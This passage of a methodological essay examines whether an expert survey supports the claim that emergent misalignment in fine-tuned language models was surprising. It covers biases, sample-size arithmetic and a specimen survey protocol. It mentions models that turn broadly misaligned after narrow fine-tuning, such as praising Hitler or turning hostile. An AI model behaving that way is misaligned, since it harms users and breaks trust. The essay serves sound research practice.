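| The real entries came from the model's most bizarre answers | Too high, as a measure of surprise at misbehaviour in general | No | How the team chose the entries, and whether it gave frequencies |
| Respondents guessed that something odd had happened | Too low | No | The invitation, and which results respondents thought were real |
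| Friends wanted to help | Too high | Only roughly, from studies of strangers | Who sent the survey, and who could see the answers |
| The sample was small | Either | Anyone could calculate it from the number of respondents | That number |
| The team would not have mentioned an unsurprising survey | Too high | No | A dated plan, or a list of the team's other surveys |

Counting the entries in each direction doesn't show which way the survey erred, because one large bias can outweigh several small ones. The decoys are probably the most important unknown, because dull ones would have raised the ratings no matter how the team chose its respondents.

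The choice of real entries matters nearly as much. On Daniel Filan's podcast, AXRP (2025), Filan said the misaligned answers in the paper seemed campy. Evans replied that the team had read many answers and put some of the more colourful ones in the paper's figures, partly because they were amusing and over the top. If the survey's entries came from the same selection, respondents were rating answers that were stranger than the model's typical ones.

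The team could resolve much of this by publishing the survey form and the anonymized answers, if it still has them. These would show the description, the decoys, the ratings and the number of respondents. The team would have to explain separately how it chose its respondents and whether it would have reported an unsurprising result.

### Why the number of respondents matters

If every member of a random sample was surprised, the largest share of the field that could plausibly be unsurprised is the value of q that satisfies

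(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

where n is the number of respondents. The left side is the chance that a random sample of n people contains nobody from the unsurprised share. For eight respondents, q is 31%. In other words, if 31% of the field had expected the result, a random sample of eight would still miss all of them one time in 20. For 80 respondents, q is only 4%.

A small survey is even less informative if some respondents weren't surprised. If seven of eight respondents were surprised, up to 47% of the field might not have been. If 70 of 80 were surprised, the proportion would be the same, but the limit would be about 20%.

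These limits assume random sampling. If eight colleagues' opinions were as correlated as those of the 20 colleagues in the earlier example (r = 0.2), the eight would count as about three randomly sampled respondents. Even if all eight were surprised, up to 59% of the field might not be.

Owain Evans's "little" survey could have had eight respondents or 40. Completed projects on the prediction platform had a median of 79 forecasts, according to the World Bank post. Daniel Evans and colleagues tentatively find that five forecasts are enough to get most of the benefit of averaging, but five people are too few to show what share of a field would have been surprised.

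### The case for trusting the survey, and the case against

The best reason to trust the survey is that it is consistent with the other evidence about the discovery. Evans told AXRP that he was sceptical at first and suspected that fine-tuning had broken the model, so that it gave random answers. Filan, who regularly interviews AI safety researchers, said it wouldn't have occurred to him to test for such an effect. Those who claim to have expected the result have cited no dated prediction, and several of the likely biases would have made respondents less surprised.

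On this view, the survey needs to provide only modest evidence if the reader already thinks the result was probably unexpected. For example, if surveys of this kind signal surprise for 90% of truly unexpected results and 30% of others, then a survey that signals surprise raises a 70% probability that the result was unexpected to about 88%, by Bayes' rule.

The best argument against trusting the survey is that the team might have got high ratings whatever the field believed. If the respondents were friends of the team and the decoys were dull, even people who half-expected the model to misbehave would have called its praise for Hitler very surprising. If 90% of unexpected results and 80% of other results would get high ratings, then high ratings are almost no evidence, and would raise a 70% probability that the result was unexpected to only 72%. The team also had an obvious interest in getting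 high ratings, and it didn't cite the survey when a *Nature* referee disputed that the result was surprising.

Surprise among experts may also be weak evidence that they misunderstood how models generalise. *An Emergent Mirage* suggests that the misbehaviour may partly reflect quirks of the training data and the evaluation. If so, researchers who thought the result unlikely may have had sound expectations for most similar experiments and been wrong about this one.

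The two arguments differ mainly over how often the survey would have indicated surprise at a result that researchers half-expected. The decoys and the other ratings would largely answer that question, but they are missing. Until they are available, it is reasonable to believe that the particular results surprised most of the people the team asked. The survey adds little to the separate evidence that the wider field was surprised, and it can't support the claim that experts failed to predict broad misalignment.

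However, an explanation of the effect wouldn't contradict the survey. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) investigates whether the generalisation is really "emergent" given the model before fine-tuning, by comparing its internal representations of different data. Even if the result follows naturally from those representations, it could still surprise researchers who had never examined them.

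### A specimen protocol

Teams have little guidance on running or reporting these surveys. BITSS, which supports the prediction platform, says on an undated page that there were no common standards for collecting forecasts, and Daniel Evans and colleagues still described best practice as unclear in 2025. In their earlier talk, they suggested choosing forecasters by less arbitrary rules, asking for confidence along with each prediction, and using statistical tests that allow for uncertainty. But a team that records confidence shouldn't give confident forecasters extra weight, because DellaVigna and Vivalt found that such forecasters tended to be less accurate.

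The following protocol is for a team that already has a striking result. In this invented example, the team found that fine-tuning a model on bad tax advice makes it hostile in unrelated conversations.

1. Two weeks before release, the team defines its population as everyone who has published on fine-tuning language models at three named conferences in the past two years. An outsider draws 200 names from the list at random.

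2. The outsider asks three other researchers, who don't know the result, to predict it in their own words. Their predictions become decoys, along with real results from published fine-tuning experiments.

3. The team writes neutral descriptions of the tax experiment and two of its other unpublished experiments, one of which had a null result. It attaches ten randomly chosen training examples to each.

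4. The team deposits a dated plan with a registry that can keep it private until release. The plan contains every question, the closing time and the rule for excluding answers. It also defines surprise, for example as at least two-thirds of respondents giving the result a probability below 10%. It states that the team already has its results and describes any trial run.

5. Two days before release, the outsider sends the survey without naming the team. For each experiment, respondents first write what they expect, then give the probability of a precisely defined outcome, and only then rate the list. They can't return to earlier answers. At the end, they say what they had heard about the experiments and which results they think occurred.

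6. The survey closes when the paper appears. The outsider removes the names, and someone who doesn't know the results sorts the written predictions.

7. The team publishes the answers for all three experiments, whatever they show.

The invitation could read:

> We are asking 200 researchers to predict the results of three experiments in which we fine-tuned a language model. We drew your name at random from researchers who have written conference papers on fine-tuning. We already have the results, and an experiment may have had no effect. We will publish everyone's answers, without names, whatever they show. Please don't discuss the survey with anyone before it closes.

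The main weakness of this protocol is the short deadline. If a fifth of the 200 replied, the team would have 40 answers. Even if all 40 respondents were surprised, up to 7% of the field could be unsurprised, and that assumes the respondents were typical. Strangers who answer within two days may not be. A team that trusts its respondents to keep the experiment confidential could start a week earlier and send a reminder.

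The threshold for calling a result surprising is arbitrary, and another team might reasonably choose 5% or 20%. It matters more that the team chooses the threshold before it sees the answers. Readers who prefer a different threshold can apply it to the published answers.

### The minimum a paper should publish

A small team may have time only to send colleagues a form. Its survey can still be worth reporting if an appendix to the paper includes:

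- how the team chose the people it asked, how many it asked, how many answered and how many of them it knew;
- the dates on which the team first saw the result, ran the survey and released the paper;
- the full text of the invitation, the description of the experiment and the questions, including every outcome on the list;
- each respondent's answers, without names, for the decoys as well as the real results;
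- how many respondents had heard about the result or guessed it, with the findings both including and excluding them;
- any plan that the team wrote beforehand, with its date, or a statement that there was none;
- any other surveys or trial runs about the same experiment, and whether the team surveyed people about its other experiments.

In a field of a few dozen people, colleagues may recognise one another's answers even without names. The team can then publish the number of respondents who chose each rating for each outcome instead of individual answers. Readers can still compare the ratings of the real results with those of the decoys.

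An abstract has room for only the most important of these facts. It should say how many people responded, who they were, and whether they made predictions or rated a list, because other researchers will probably copy from the abstract without reading the appendix.
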